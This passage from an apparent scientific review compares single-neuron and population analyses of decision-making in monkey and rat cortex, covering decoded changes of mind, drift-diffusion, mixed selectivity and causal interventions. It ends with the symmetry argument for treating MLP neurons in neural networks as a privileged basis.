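It is less clear how the alternation leads to a choice. Rich and Wallis found no sign that the orbitofrontal cortex had to be in a particular value state when the monkey responded, so the last decoded state is not simply the decision. Balewski and colleagues looked for a link to the choice in the cingulate cortex, where activity related to the direction of the lever movement built up over roughly 300 milliseconds before the response. This signal was stronger 100 milliseconds after the orbitofrontal cortex represented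 the option the monkey would choose than after it represented the other one. They compared states from the same trials and at similar times, because otherwise the difference could have come from chosen states occurring later or in easier trials. Only 18 of 184 cingulate cells showed a detectable effect individually.

Even a real alternation might follow the animal's gaze. Wallis notes that the activity of orbitofrontal cells can depend on whether the monkey is looking at a picture, and the two monkeys in the later study averaged 2.0 and 1.4 eye movements per free choice. An alternation driven by looking back and forth would still be part of how the monkey decides, but it would be less hidden.

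### Changes of mind in free choices

*Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2015) examines monkeys' decisions between two equally rewarded reaches. A monkey saw two targets behind virtual barriers and waited up to a second for a signal to move. The barriers could make a target easy, difficult or impossible to reach, so some trials allowed only one choice and others two. A barrier changed partway through about 58% of trials.

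Each monkey had two 96-electrode implants, one in the dorsal premotor cortex and one in the primary motor cortex. The implants picked up between 96 and 196 units, some of them single cells and some small groups of cells that the electrodes couldn't separate. The researchers counted spikes in 20-millisecond bins, then smoothed the counts and reduced them to 12 dimensions. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two categories, on forced choices alone. It did better than logistic regression on trials kept out of training. Because the smoothing and reduction were also linear, the result was a weighted sum of the cells' activity, with weights that stayed the same throughout the trial.

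Just before the movement, the decoder identified the target on 99% of forced choices in one monkey and 94% in the other. In the datasets with at least 1,000 trials, it was nearly as accurate on free choices (96% and 88%). The cells' average responses to free and forced choices were also similar. Of 104 units with a significant preference, 102 preferred the same target in both. From these averages alone, an experimenter might have concluded that free and forced choices differed only in the stimulus.

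The single-trial traces showed that some free choices were different. To count as a change of mind, a trial had to meet three conditions at least 160 milliseconds after the maze appeared:

- The decoded choice switched sides.
- At some point its value was at least ten times as likely on a forced left choice as on a forced right one.
- At some other point the reverse was true.

On average, 13% of free choices met these conditions, compared with 2% of forced choices. The forced-choice rate estimates how often noise alone produces a large swing, since the monkey had nothing to waver between. The free-choice rate ranged from 3% to 24% across the seven datasets, but was higher than the forced-choice rate in all of them.

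Other trials tested whether the decoder could detect a change of plan that the experimenters had caused. When a barrier suddenly opened a second route, the monkey either switched to the new target or kept to the old one. The decoder showed a large swing on 40% of the trials where the monkey switched and 5% of those where it didn't. It probably missed many of the other switches because they came in the last 200 milliseconds before the movement, which the analysis left out.

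In another test, a barrier blocked one of two open targets at about the time of the signal to move. If the decoder indicated that the monkey was planning to reach for the blocked target, the monkey should have needed extra time. In these trials, one monkey's median response was 68 milliseconds slower and the other's was 24 milliseconds slower, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

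Slow responses had more than one explanation. When a new option appeared and the monkey ignored it, the response was sometimes slow even though the decoded choice remained steady. Kaufman and colleagues call this hesitation. In one dataset, the monkey also took a median of 56 milliseconds longer to start when it had two good options and no time to prepare. On those trials, slow responses were associated with an early decoded choice that pointed the wrong way. The researchers interpret this as indecision, though it appeared in only one of the seven datasets.

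The 2% baseline may be somewhat too low for free choices, because the decoder was less accurate on them. Accuracy was only 80% in the two smaller datasets. Retraining the decoder on free choices didn't improve its accuracy, so a different neural code probably doesn't explain the drop. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the monkey changed its mind after the last decoded moment, but noisier activity during free choices would also lower accuracy, and would produce some false reversals. The data came from five of 18 recording days. Most of the other days were left out because the task had changed or equipment was missing, but one was left out because its activity could not be decoded at all.

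### Acting on the decoded state

The best test of whether a decoded fluctuation is real is to interrupt the animal during one and ask for its answer. Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, did this with two monkeys that watched moving dots and reported their direction by reaching. They recorded 192 channels in the same two motor areas. Every 10 milliseconds, a linear decoder trained on earlier sessions updated the decision variable from the last 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity.

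In the first experiment, the computer removed the dots as soon as the decision variable reached a preset value, and the monkey had to answer immediately. The decision variable was in units of log odds, so a value of 3 in favor of one side predicts that the monkey will choose that side 95% of the time. Over 5,876 trials, the observed choices differed from the predictions by an average of 1.7 percentage points in one monkey and 1.9 in the other. If large values had mostly been noise, the monkeys would have chosen the favored side much less often than predicted.

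The decoder also captured information about individual trials that averages miss. The motion on the screen predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's. Adding the average decision variable for that motion strength and moment improved accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while adding the value from the individual trial improved it by more than 10.

In the second experiment, the computer waited for an apparent change of mind, where the decision variable settled on one side and then crossed to the other. It detected 985 in one monkey and 1,727 in the other. These changes were more frequent when the motion was weak or moderate, corrected errors more often than they caused them, and became rarer later in the trial. Earlier behavioural studies had found the same patterns, and nobody had trained the decoder to reproduce them.

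This experiment directly tested only the final preference in each change of mind, because the monkey reported only that one. The first experiment supports the initial preference, since similar decoder values had predicted choices accurately there. In the first monkey, predictions after a reversal were off by 9.3 points, compared with 3.8 in the second, and its choices agreed with the decoder less often than expected. Peixoto and colleagues suggest that the earlier preference still influenced its decision. Selecting trials for a rare swing also selects some noise, which would lower agreement too.

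The third experiment added a weak 200-millisecond pulse of motion when the decision variable reached a chosen level. The pulses slightly changed both the neural signal and the choice, but had less effect when the decision variable was already large or when they came late in the trial. This suggests that the monkeys committed to a choice and stopped responding to new evidence, and that they needed less evidence to commit as time passed.

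In all three experiments, the computer changed the dots but did not manipulate the neurons. The results therefore validate the decoder's output as a measure of the decision, but do not show that the recorded cells cause it. Peixoto and colleagues call the decision variable a proxy, based on a small sample of neurons and a mechanism that is probably not strictly linear.

### Separating a judgement from a movement

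In the experiments with dots and mazes, choosing an answer also meant choosing a movement. Charlton and Goris separated the two in *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys judged whether a pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise and looked at a target with the matching tilt. The targets swapped sides at random, so the same judgement could require an eye movement to the left or the right.

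The researchers recorded 489 units over 29 sessions, about 17 per session, in a prefrontal area involved in selecting eye movements. Many units responded to both the judgement and the movement, and the tilt a unit preferred had no obvious relation to the direction it preferred. This is the same kind of mixed selectivity that cells A and B had. In each 50-millisecond bin, the researchers decoded one decision variable for the judgement and another for the movement.

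The judgement signal began to rise within 150 milliseconds of the pattern's appearance. It rose before the movement signal in 55 of 64 decoded trajectories in one monkey and 33 of 52 in the other. The judgement signal depended on how strongly the pattern was tilted, while the movement signal was much the same for easy and hard decisions. The judgement signal still usually rose first when the pattern had no tilt, so differences between stimuli alone do not explain the order.

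This rules out the idea that the monkeys deliberated only about where to look. It is weaker evidence that they finished judging before they planned the movement. A model in which the judgment and the plan developed together fitted better in 8 of 13 sessions for one monkey, but in only 1 of 16 for the other.

The trajectories were averages over all trials with the same outcome, because single trials were too noisy to read. They therefore could not show whether the monkey wavered on a particular trial. An average trajectory can hide differences between trials, just as a single cell's average can. Decoding from many cells still helped by separating two signals that overlapped in the same units.

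### Steps or ramps in parietal cortex

Churchland and colleagues had rejected sudden jumps in LIP based on the variance of spike counts. Latimer and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, reached a different conclusion by fitting two models to the spikes of one cell at a time. In one model, the firing rate drifted noisily towards a bound. In the other, it jumped once, at a random time, to a higher or lower level. The jumping model was better for roughly three-quarters of the cells that distinguished the choices.

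Shadlen and colleagues replied in 2016 that the comparison relied on unsupported assumptions about when the animals were accumulating evidence, and that the jumping model explained other LIP data less well. Latimer and colleagues answered that their finding concerned which of two models better described most cells' spike trains, and that the reply did not overturn it. Both sides could be partly right, since the jumping model could describe those spike trains better than its rival and still be wrong.

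Detecting a decision signal on a single trial requires recording many cells that respond to the same target. This was difficult in LIP because, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains, such cells are scattered with little or no anatomical order. New probes with many recording sites made it possible to record enough of them at once. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded between 54 and 203 LIP cells at a time from two monkeys over eight sessions, as the animals judged moving dots and answered when ready.

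The researchers combined the cells into a single signal in three ways:

- They fitted weights so that the signal approximated a straight ramp on each trial, ending at the eye movement.
- They used the direction in which the population's activity varied most, which explained 44% of the variance.
- They took a plain average of the cells that responded to one of the two targets, which made up about 15% of the recorded cells.

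All three gave similar traces on the same trials. Averaged over trials, the signals were ramps that rose faster for stronger motion. On single trials they wandered and spread apart, as expected under drift-diffusion, where the evidence pushes the decision variable steadily towards one option while random fluctuations accumulate.

The first method fits a smooth ramp to every trial, which could explain why the traces ramp but not why they wander in the way diffusion predicts. The plain average used no fitted weights.

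Steinemann and colleagues then measured how the signal varied over the first 300 milliseconds of evidence accumulation, on 5,927 trials with little or no coherent motion. The variance grew over time, and the correlations between the signal's values at different times were close to what diffusion predicts. For pure diffusion, the correlation between times *s* and *t*, with *s* earlier, is √(*s*/*t*). For example, the values at 100 and 400 milliseconds would have a correlation of 0.5, and the variance would quadruple between those times.

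These two statistics can't settle the dispute, however, because jumps can produce the same values. Suppose the signal on each trial starts at zero and jumps once, up or down with equal probability. After 100 milliseconds, 10% of trials have jumped, and after 400 milliseconds, 40% have. The variance again quadruples, and the correlation is √(0.1/0.4), which is also 0.5. But with jumps, most individual traces would stay flat while a few moved a long way, whereas with diffusion they would all wander. The traces that Steinemann and colleagues show look much more like diffusion.

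The same signal, decoded from LIP, also predicted the monkeys' choices about as well as a decoder of simulated diffusion predicted the simulated choices. One set of decoder weights, trained on activity 450 milliseconds after the motion began, predicted choices from activity at other times nearly as well as weights trained for each moment. *Tracking the evolution of a single choice* (Talluri and Nienborg, 2024), a commentary on the study, describes the recordings as further evidence for drift-diffusion.

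The recordings make it unlikely that the whole population jumps at once, but they are weaker evidence about any one cell. If 20 cells each jumped once at different times, their average would climb in 20 small steps, and spiking noise would blur these into a ramp. Latimer and colleagues could therefore be right that some cells jump, even if the population's signal diffuses. Testing this requires a model of how each cell follows the shared variable, such as the one in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*.

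### Following changes of mind without decoding them

A cell's average activity can reveal changes of mind if the experimenter knows when they happened. In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) estimated those times from behaviour. Five rats heard clicks from the left and the right, averaging 38 per second on one side and 2 on the other. The busier side switched at random about once per second, and the rat had to report which side was busier when the clicks stopped. About two-thirds of trials had at least one switch.

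The researchers fitted a model of evidence accumulation to each rat's choices, using an average of 108,126 trials per rat and no neural data. The model adds up the clicks, gradually discounts the older ones, and estimates at each moment which side the rat favours. When the estimate switches sides, the rat has probably changed its provisional choice.

The recordings came from the frontal orienting fields, a part of the rat's frontal cortex that helps prepare turning movements. The analysis focused on the 103 of 579 active units that fired differently before left and right choices. Their firing reversed within 100 milliseconds of a change of mind predicted by the model, but each cell's tuning to the accumulated evidence stayed the same. That tuning followed a single S-shaped curve, multiplied by a gain that increased early in the trial and levelled off at the earliest time the rat might have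 to act.

The result limits the case for decoding many cells at once. In this task, analysing one cell at a time was enough to show that the provisional choice had changed, because the clicks and the model gave the timing that would otherwise have to come from single-trial decoding. The method works best for changes caused by the clicks. It would be much less useful for the free choices in the maze, where some reversals had no external cause and a behavioural model would have little information about when they happened.

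## Checking what a population result adds to its single cells

A recording from many cells can reveal something that their tuning curves missed for three different reasons:

- Averaging: the curve combines trials on which the cell did different things.
- The wrong variable: the cell follows something other than the quantity on the horizontal axis.
- Joint activity: the information lies in how several cells fire relative to one another, so no curve for a single cell could contain it.

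If averaging hides a signal, the analyst can align the trials to the right event or examine them one at a time. If a cell was plotted against the wrong variable, the analyst can plot it against a different one. Only information in the joint activity shows a limit of single-neuron analysis itself, because describing each cell separately, however well, can't recover it.

The alternating cell from the earlier example had a flat average over trials. Plotting its firing rate against the option under consideration gives a simple tuning curve with two points, 30 spikes per second for A and 10 for B. The analyst may need a population recording to find out which option the animal is considering, but the resulting curve is a better description of the single cell.

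### Inferring a hidden variable and each cell's tuning to it

Plotting cells' firing against the wrong variable can make the cells look more different than they are. Suppose a decision variable *x* starts each trial at 0 and moves steadily to +1 before a left choice or −1 before a right choice. Cell E fires at 10 spikes per second when *x* is 0 and at 30 when *x* is 1. Cell F fires at 10 when *x* is 0, at 30 when *x* is 0.5, and at 10 again when *x* is 1. Before a left choice, E's rate climbs while F's rises and then falls. If *x* takes 300 milliseconds to reach 1 on easy trials and 600 on hard ones, F peaks at 150 milliseconds on easy trials and 300 on hard ones. An analyst who plotted both cells against time might conclude that E accumulates evidence and F does something else, although both firing rates are fixed functions of *x*.

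Nobody can observe *x*, so Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, inferred it from the spikes at the same time as each cell's tuning to it. Two monkeys, T and O, looked at a still checkerboard of 225 red and green squares and, when ready, touched the target matching the more common colour. A probe with 16 recording sites in the dorsal premotor cortex picked up about 16 units per session from monkey T and about 9 from monkey O.

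The researchers kept only the harder checkerboards, because they needed enough errors to see how the activity behaved on the way to the wrong choice. From 996 units they selected 216 that fired fast enough, had at least 560 trials and distinguished left from right choices better than the median unit did. They then fitted a model with two parts:

d*x*/d*t* = −*D* × dΦ/d*x* + √(2*D*) × noise

firing rate of cell *i* = *f*ᵢ(*x*)

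The variable *x* tends to move downhill on the landscape Φ while random noise of strength *D* perturbs it, and the trial ends when *x* reaches +1 or −1. *f*ᵢ is the cell's tuning curve. Both the landscape and the tuning curves could take any smooth shape, whereas earlier models had usually assumed that a cell's rate only rises or only falls with the hidden variable.

Every spike, and every silence, is evidence about *x*. A spike from cell E triples the odds of *x* = 1 over *x* = 0, because the cell fires three times as fast when *x* = 1. If E then stays silent for 50 milliseconds, the odds fall to about 37% of that tripled value. A spike from F doesn't distinguish 0 from 1, but it makes 0.5 more likely. For any proposed landscape and set of tuning curves, a computer can add up the probability of the recorded spikes over every path that *x* might have taken. It then adjusts the landscape,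 the noise, the starting points and the tuning curves to make the recorded spikes more probable. The fitting does not use the animal's choices.

A model this flexible can easily fit noise, so Genkin and colleagues fitted the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials separately and kept the most detailed solution that was consistent across the two halves.

They first fit the model to one cell at a time, which worked for 117 of 128 units in monkey T and 67 of 88 in monkey O. Most of the failures were units in which the model found no decision signal. Where the fit worked, the landscapes were very similar from cell to cell, with a slope leading down to the correct choice and a single barrier in front of the wrong one. The slope was steeper and the barrier higher for easier checkerboards. The tuning curves differed between cells. The model also predicted each cell's spikes better than the cell's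 own trial average did, even with trials sorted by the animal's choice. The variation it left unexplained closely tracked an independent estimate of how irregularly each cell spikes, so there was probably little else to explain.

Cells with similar landscapes may still follow separate paths. On a given trial, one cell could be heading for "left" while its neighbour headed for "right". To test this, the researchers fitted all the cells recorded in a session with one shared *x*, which should make the predictions worse if the paths are separate. The shared model was better than separate models in monkey T and not significantly different from them in monkey O. In a stricter test, the researchers inferred *x* from all the cells but one and used it to predict the remaining cell's spikes. These predictions were clearly better than that cell's own trial average in monkey T, but the improvement was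 not quite significant in monkey O (*p* = 0.07).

The final position of the inferred *x* also correctly predicted a median of 90% of choices in monkey T and 73% in monkey O, compared with 69% and 59% when the model used only one cell. The population-based predictions were more accurate than those of a logistic regression decoder that, unlike the model, was trained on the choices.

This partly restores the tuning curve. The cells' average responses varied and were sometimes hard to interpret, but each cell had a stable curve when plotted against the decision variable. The curves were nearly the same whether the model had one cell or a whole population (a correlation of about 0.89). They can also explain why the linear decoding weights that best predict a choice often change during the trial. A decoder trained early in the trial would give cell F a large weight, because F has begun to rise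 before left choices only. Late in the trial, when F is back at 10, the weight would be close to zero, even though F's tuning has not changed.

The restoration is only partial. Reading *x* accurately on a single trial still takes many cells. The selected units were the half with the clearest choice signals, so other premotor cells may follow something else. Every version of the model had one hidden variable per cell, so the comparison tested one shared variable against several separate ones and didn't test whether cells followed one variable or two. The model also doesn't identify the circuit. Genkin and colleagues showed that a network with two competing pools of identical cells could have the same dynamics as a network with widely distributed connections, although tuning curves were uniform within each pool of the first network and varied in the second.

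### Two cells that are informative only together

The third reason is different in kind. Suppose that two cells, G and H, each fire at either 10 or 30 spikes per second, and that the animal chooses left when they agree and right when they differ:

| Cell G | Cell H | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Left |
| 10 | 10 | Left |
| 30 | 10 | Right |
| 10 | 30 | Right |

If the four states are equally common, G fires at 30 spikes per second on half the trials before each choice. It therefore averages 20 before either choice, its choice probability is exactly 0.5, and its rate on a single trial doesn't help predict the choice. The same is true of H. The two rates together predict every choice. For example, the product of their deviations from 20, (G − 20) × (H − 20), is +100 before every left choice and −100 before every right one.

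A weighted sum of the two cells can get at most three of the four states right. This matters for the decoding experiments because most of them used weighted sums. If the average of a weighted sum differs before left and right choices, the average of at least one of its cells must differ too. The decoders that detected changes of mind were therefore combining signals that individual cells already carried, and their main advantage was not having to average over trials.

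A weighted sum can still gain from combining cells that share noise. Suppose G's rate is 20 + 5*c* + *n*, where *c* is +1 for left and −1 for right, and *n* is noise, equally likely to be +10 or −10. H's rate is 20 + *n*. H carries no information about the choice by itself, so an analyst would probably discard it. But G − H is 5*c*, which gives the choice perfectly. G alone fires at 15 or 35 before left choices and at 5 or 25 before right ones, so no single threshold on its rate separates the two.

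Both examples count against explaining a decision with one neuron. They don't count against using individual neurons as the coordinates for describing it, because "left if G and H agree" is a short rule about two named cells.

### Mixed selectivity and linear readouts

In many models, a downstream cell adds up its inputs with fixed weights and responds if the total crosses a threshold. Such a cell could not detect whether G and H agree from those two inputs alone. It could if it also received input from a cell K that fires at 30 when both G and H are at 30, and at 10 otherwise. The sum G + H − 2K is 0 when G and H agree and 20 when they differ, so a threshold of 10 separates the choices.

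K has nonlinear mixed selectivity, which means its response to one variable depends on the value of another. A linear mixture, such as a cell that fired at half of G's rate plus half of H's, would add nothing here, because any weighted sum that includes it is already a weighted sum of G and H.

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) made this idea central to the study of the prefrontal cortex. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* recounts their analysis of populations of prefrontal cells in monkeys performing a memory task. They showed that a population's dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to specify all its responses, is higher when cells respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when they respond to one condition or to a linear mixture. The four states of G and H lie in a plane. Adding K moves one of them out of that plane, so specifying all four takes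 three coordinates.

Adding K increases the number of classifications a linear readout can make. There are 16 ways to label four states as "left" or "right". With G and H alone, a weighted sum and a threshold can produce 14 of them, all but "agree" and "differ". With K, they can produce all 16. The number of possible classifications grows exponentially with dimensionality, so an animal could in principle learn a new rule by changing the readout weights without changing the recorded cells. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes as a function of the specific ongoing task* describes another proposed advantage, that a population can carry several variables with little interference when another cell reads out one of them.

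It is less clear how much nonlinear mixing the cortex does. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats nonlinear mixing as the normal case and linear mixing as marginal. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only a limited amount of nonlinear mixing in both areas, with more in the prefrontal cortex. Theory also doesn't fully match the data on where the mixing comes from. Fixed random connections are enough to produce mixed selectivity in a model, but Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity seen in PFC*, found that such models only partly explained the pattern in recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in sequence.

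K is easy to describe on its own, although researchers often cite mixed selectivity like K's as a reason to stop studying single neurons. A table with four entries gives its response to every combination of G and H. K looks confusing only when it is plotted against one variable instead of both. Three cells represent two variables here, so this is not superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. Mixed selectivity does make a cell hard to name, and it makes a full description longer as the number of variables grows. With ten two-valued variables, the table for one cell would have 1,024 entries.

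### Whether cells come in classes

A neuron-level account is much shorter if the cells fall into classes, because three descriptions might then cover 500 cells. Without classes, every cell needs its own set of weights. One test for classes is to plot each cell's weight for one variable against its weight for another. Classes should appear as separate clumps, and arbitrary mixtures as a single cloud.

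Some populations appear to have no distinct classes of cell. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* cites work by Raposo and by Blanchard for the view that the weights vary from cell to cell without forming categories. *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction* summarised each cell's response by its scores on a few patterns common to the population. The distribution of scores had a single peak and no obvious clusters. The researchers still sorted the cells into response types to describe them, so a paper can report types of cell without having found distinct classes.

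The best evidence that neurons fall into distinct classes comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, where researchers distinguish offer value, chosen value and chosen juice cells. These groups also differ in how they adapt to the range of values on offer. Offer value cells adapt to the range of their own juice, chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two juices' ranges, and chosen juice cells do not adapt. The labels alone are weak evidence for classes, because assigning every cell to its best-fitting variable produces groups even when the cells vary continuously. But it would be odd for arbitrary divisions of a continuum to differ so neatly in a second property.

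*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that when monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same, some prefrontal cells responded only to number, to the order of the numbers or to the decision, while others responded to combinations of these. The population represented the numbers in detail but the decision in only a few dimensions. A readout of "same" or "different" also worked on pairs of numbers it had not been trained on. High dimensionality may therefore help while the animal is combining information and matter less once it has an answer.

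Separate signals do not require separate cells, as the directions for value and choice in the earlier example show. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations in parietal cortex* reports recordings from 3,566 LIP cells in two monkeys. The monkeys made one eye movement to show that they had finished deciding and a second to show what they had decided. The representations of when they decided and what they decided were distinct, but this leaves open whether a list of cells or a set of directions describes them better.

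### Surrogate data

A population analysis will nearly always find some structure, because firing rates change smoothly and many cells have similar tuning. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a way to check whether such a result is more than a by-product of simpler properties. Li (2018), in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, lists the properties they treated as simpler: the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time and the correlation of the signals in different neurons. The test has four steps:

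1. Arrange the average firing rates in a three-dimensional table, with time, cells and conditions as its sides.
2. Measure the correlations along each side.
3. Generate many artificial tables that have the same correlations but are otherwise as random as possible.
4. Run the population analysis on the real table and on every artificial one, and compare the results.

If 300 of 1,000 artificial tables give a result at least as strong as the real one, the simpler properties are enough to explain the real result. If only two do, explaining it probably requires something else.

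The comparison has to treat real and artificial (surrogate) data alike. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* describes a search for population components that followed the evidence in a decision task. The researchers took the strongest correlation between the evidence and any of the top ten components, and did the same in the surrogate data. Picking the best of ten components makes a chance match more likely, and using the same selection on the surrogates accounts for this.

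Choosing which properties to preserve is harder. Kimmel and colleagues wanted to know whether the orbitofrontal representations of value and choice were really stable over time. A representation can look stable merely because strong correlations between cells limit the population's activity to a few directions, or because firing rates change too slowly for the representation to change much within a trial. Shuffling the time points preserves the first limitation but not the second, and shuffling the conditions does the reverse, so they generated surrogate data that preserved both.

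A negative result can mean there were too few cells. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found that rotating patterns of population activity passed the surrogate test, but failed it once the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match their recordings of muscles and limb movements. A positive result shows that the properties preserved in the surrogate data do not explain the structure, but it does not show that the brain uses that structure.

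The test would miss the example of G and H because it starts from average rates, and every average in that example is 20. Finding this kind of joint information requires the trial shuffle that helps separate real wavering from decoder noise. Shuffling H's activity among trials with the same choice leaves each cell's average and variability unchanged, but G and H now agree on only half the trials before left choices and half before right ones. The accuracy of a decoder based on agreement therefore falls from 100% to 50%, and this drop measures how much of the information was in the pair.

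### Silencing and stimulating cortex

Neither single-cell tuning nor a population decoder can show that the brain uses a signal. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested this in MT and LIP, the two areas that had most shaped the study of perceptual decisions. Monkeys judged the direction of a moving pattern and reported it with an eye movement. Average firing rates in LIP ramped up with the evidence. Mean choice probability, which reflects how closely a neuron's firing correlates with the choice, was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT, so by that measure LIP seemed much more important.

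The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies for hours, and confirmed with nearby electrodes that the cells had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% on average over six sessions. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and did not shift choices towards either side. The same injections did make monkeys less likely to look towards the affected side when they could freely choose either of two targets, which shows that the drug was working.

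Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, found that the LIP result depends on when choices are measured. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue in one hemisphere of four monkeys. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by the 500th, even though the cells were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session, presumably because other parts of the network were taking over.

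An average over a whole session could therefore hide a real effect, just as an average over trials can hide a change of mind. This may not fully explain the difference, since Katz and colleagues looked for compensation within and between sessions and found no signs of it. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections left too many relevant cells active, and that the earlier motion display gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time. Together, the two studies suggest that LIP contributes to these decisions but that monkeys can soon manage without much of it.

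Stimulation poses a different problem in the orbitofrontal cortex, because cells that prefer juice A and cells that prefer juice B are intermingled and an electrode excites both. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) got around this by using the fact that offer value cells adapt to the range of values, adding fewer spikes per drop when the range is wider. Suppose a drop of A is worth the same as a drop of B, and the offers go up to five drops of A and ten of B. If a cell for A adds 4 spikes per second for each drop, a cell for B would add 2. A current that adds 4 spikes per second to both therefore has the same effect as one extra drop of A and two of B. The monkey should then choose B more often, even though the electrode favoured neither group.

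The researchers tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys, applying a weak current of 50 microamps on about half the trials, chosen at random. The stimulation shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range of values, and in both animals the size of the shift was strongly correlated with the difference between the ranges. The other two classes of cell do not adapt separately to each juice, so exciting them should not have produced this bias.

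Stronger currents, of at least 100 microamps, disrupted valuation. When the two offers appeared one after the other, stimulation during either offer biased the monkey towards the other one. Stimulation during the second offer also made choices more variable, but a current that strong might have spread to nearby fibres. A follow-up by the same group, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used only 5 to 15 microamps. Choices still became more variable with stimulation during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the values, but not with stimulation during the first.

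The 50-microamp experiment is unusually good evidence for single-cell analysis. Tuning curves measured one cell at a time predicted which way crudely stimulating many cells would push the animal's choices, and the prediction depended on details of those curves that had no obvious connection with the stimulation. Correlation with the choice would have been a poor guide in both areas. When the monkeys valued two juices almost equally, chance fluctuations in offer value cells had not tipped the choice, yet exciting those cells changed what the monkeys chose. LIP activity predicted choices well, but the animals could do without much of it.

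Part of the contrast comes from the methods. Stimulation adds a misleading signal that the rest of the brain may act on at once, whereas silencing removes a signal that other areas may replace. Jeurissen and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found that stimulating LIP slightly biased choices. The 2022 stimulation study notes that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in mice made them fall back on habits such as repeating the previous choice. Some researchers now combine intervention and correlation. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* compares choice probabilities before and after silencing part of the visual cortex, to separate the component that contributes to the decision from the one that does not.

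None of these experiments tests whether the brain uses information that exists only in joint activity. Muscimol silences both G and H, and a current raises both their rates. Either intervention would disturb the decision whether it depended on the cells' separate rates or on how often they agree. A direct test would change how often the two cells agree without changing either cell's average rate, then check whether the choices changed.

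## Testing whether neurons are a privileged basis

Researchers can replace the weights in an artificial network, but they cannot rewire a monkey's cortex to test whether its decisions would stay the same under a change of coordinates. In the artificial network, they can therefore work out exactly when other directions could replace the neurons without changing what the network computes.

### The rotation argument

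In its simplest form, an MLP layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, applies a nonlinearity σ to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix *V*:

output = *V* σ(*Wx*)

Suppose we rotate the hidden activity by replacing *W* with *RW*, where *R* is a rotation. The layer still computes the same function if a new second matrix can undo the change. Without a nonlinearity this always works, because the second matrix only has to include the reverse rotation. With a nonlinearity, it works if there is an invertible matrix *C* such that

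σ(*Rz*) = *C* σ(*z*) for every *z*

In other words, rotating before the nonlinearity must have the same effect as some linear change after it.

Swapping two neurons meets this condition. ReLU, the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns (1, −2) into (1, 0). If we swap the neurons first, the point becomes (−2, 1), ReLU turns it into (0, 1), and swapping back gives the same result, (1, 0).

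Changing the next layer's weights cannot undo the effect of the 37-degree rotation from the earlier examples. ReLU turns the point (−1, −3) into (0, 0). After the rotation the same point is (1, −3), and ReLU turns it into (1, 0). The next weights would have to turn (1, 0) into (0, 0), so they could not use the first rotated coordinate. But the original points (1, 0) and (0, 0.75) have the same second rotated coordinate, 0.6, so a layer that used only that coordinate would give both the same output.

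Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes each common nonlinearity allows:

| Nonlinearity | Changes that later weights can undo |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| Sigmoid | Reordering the neurons |
| ReLU | Reordering, and multiplying each neuron by a positive number |

*Relative Representations* (2024) extends the list to GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, which allows at most reordering and rescaling.

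The argument also covers the gated neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, because the gate acts on each neuron separately. We can reorder these neurons, or double a neuron's up vector and halve its output vector, without changing the layer's output. We can also flip the signs of both vectors, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is meaningful only in combination with its output vector.

Godfrey and colleagues checked the argument on a small image classifier. They transformed the inputs to one layer's nonlinearity, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The classifier lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

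### What the argument leaves out

The argument applies directly to MLP neurons, but not to the MLP's output, which enters the residual stream without passing through another nonlinearity. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, but this doesn't favor any basis, because dividing a vector by its overall size works the same way in any rotated coordinates. If the model also multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, the next matrix can absorb those factors. The choice between measuring activations and outputs matters in practice. Arora and colleagues used activations instead of outputs and found that neurons were as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features.

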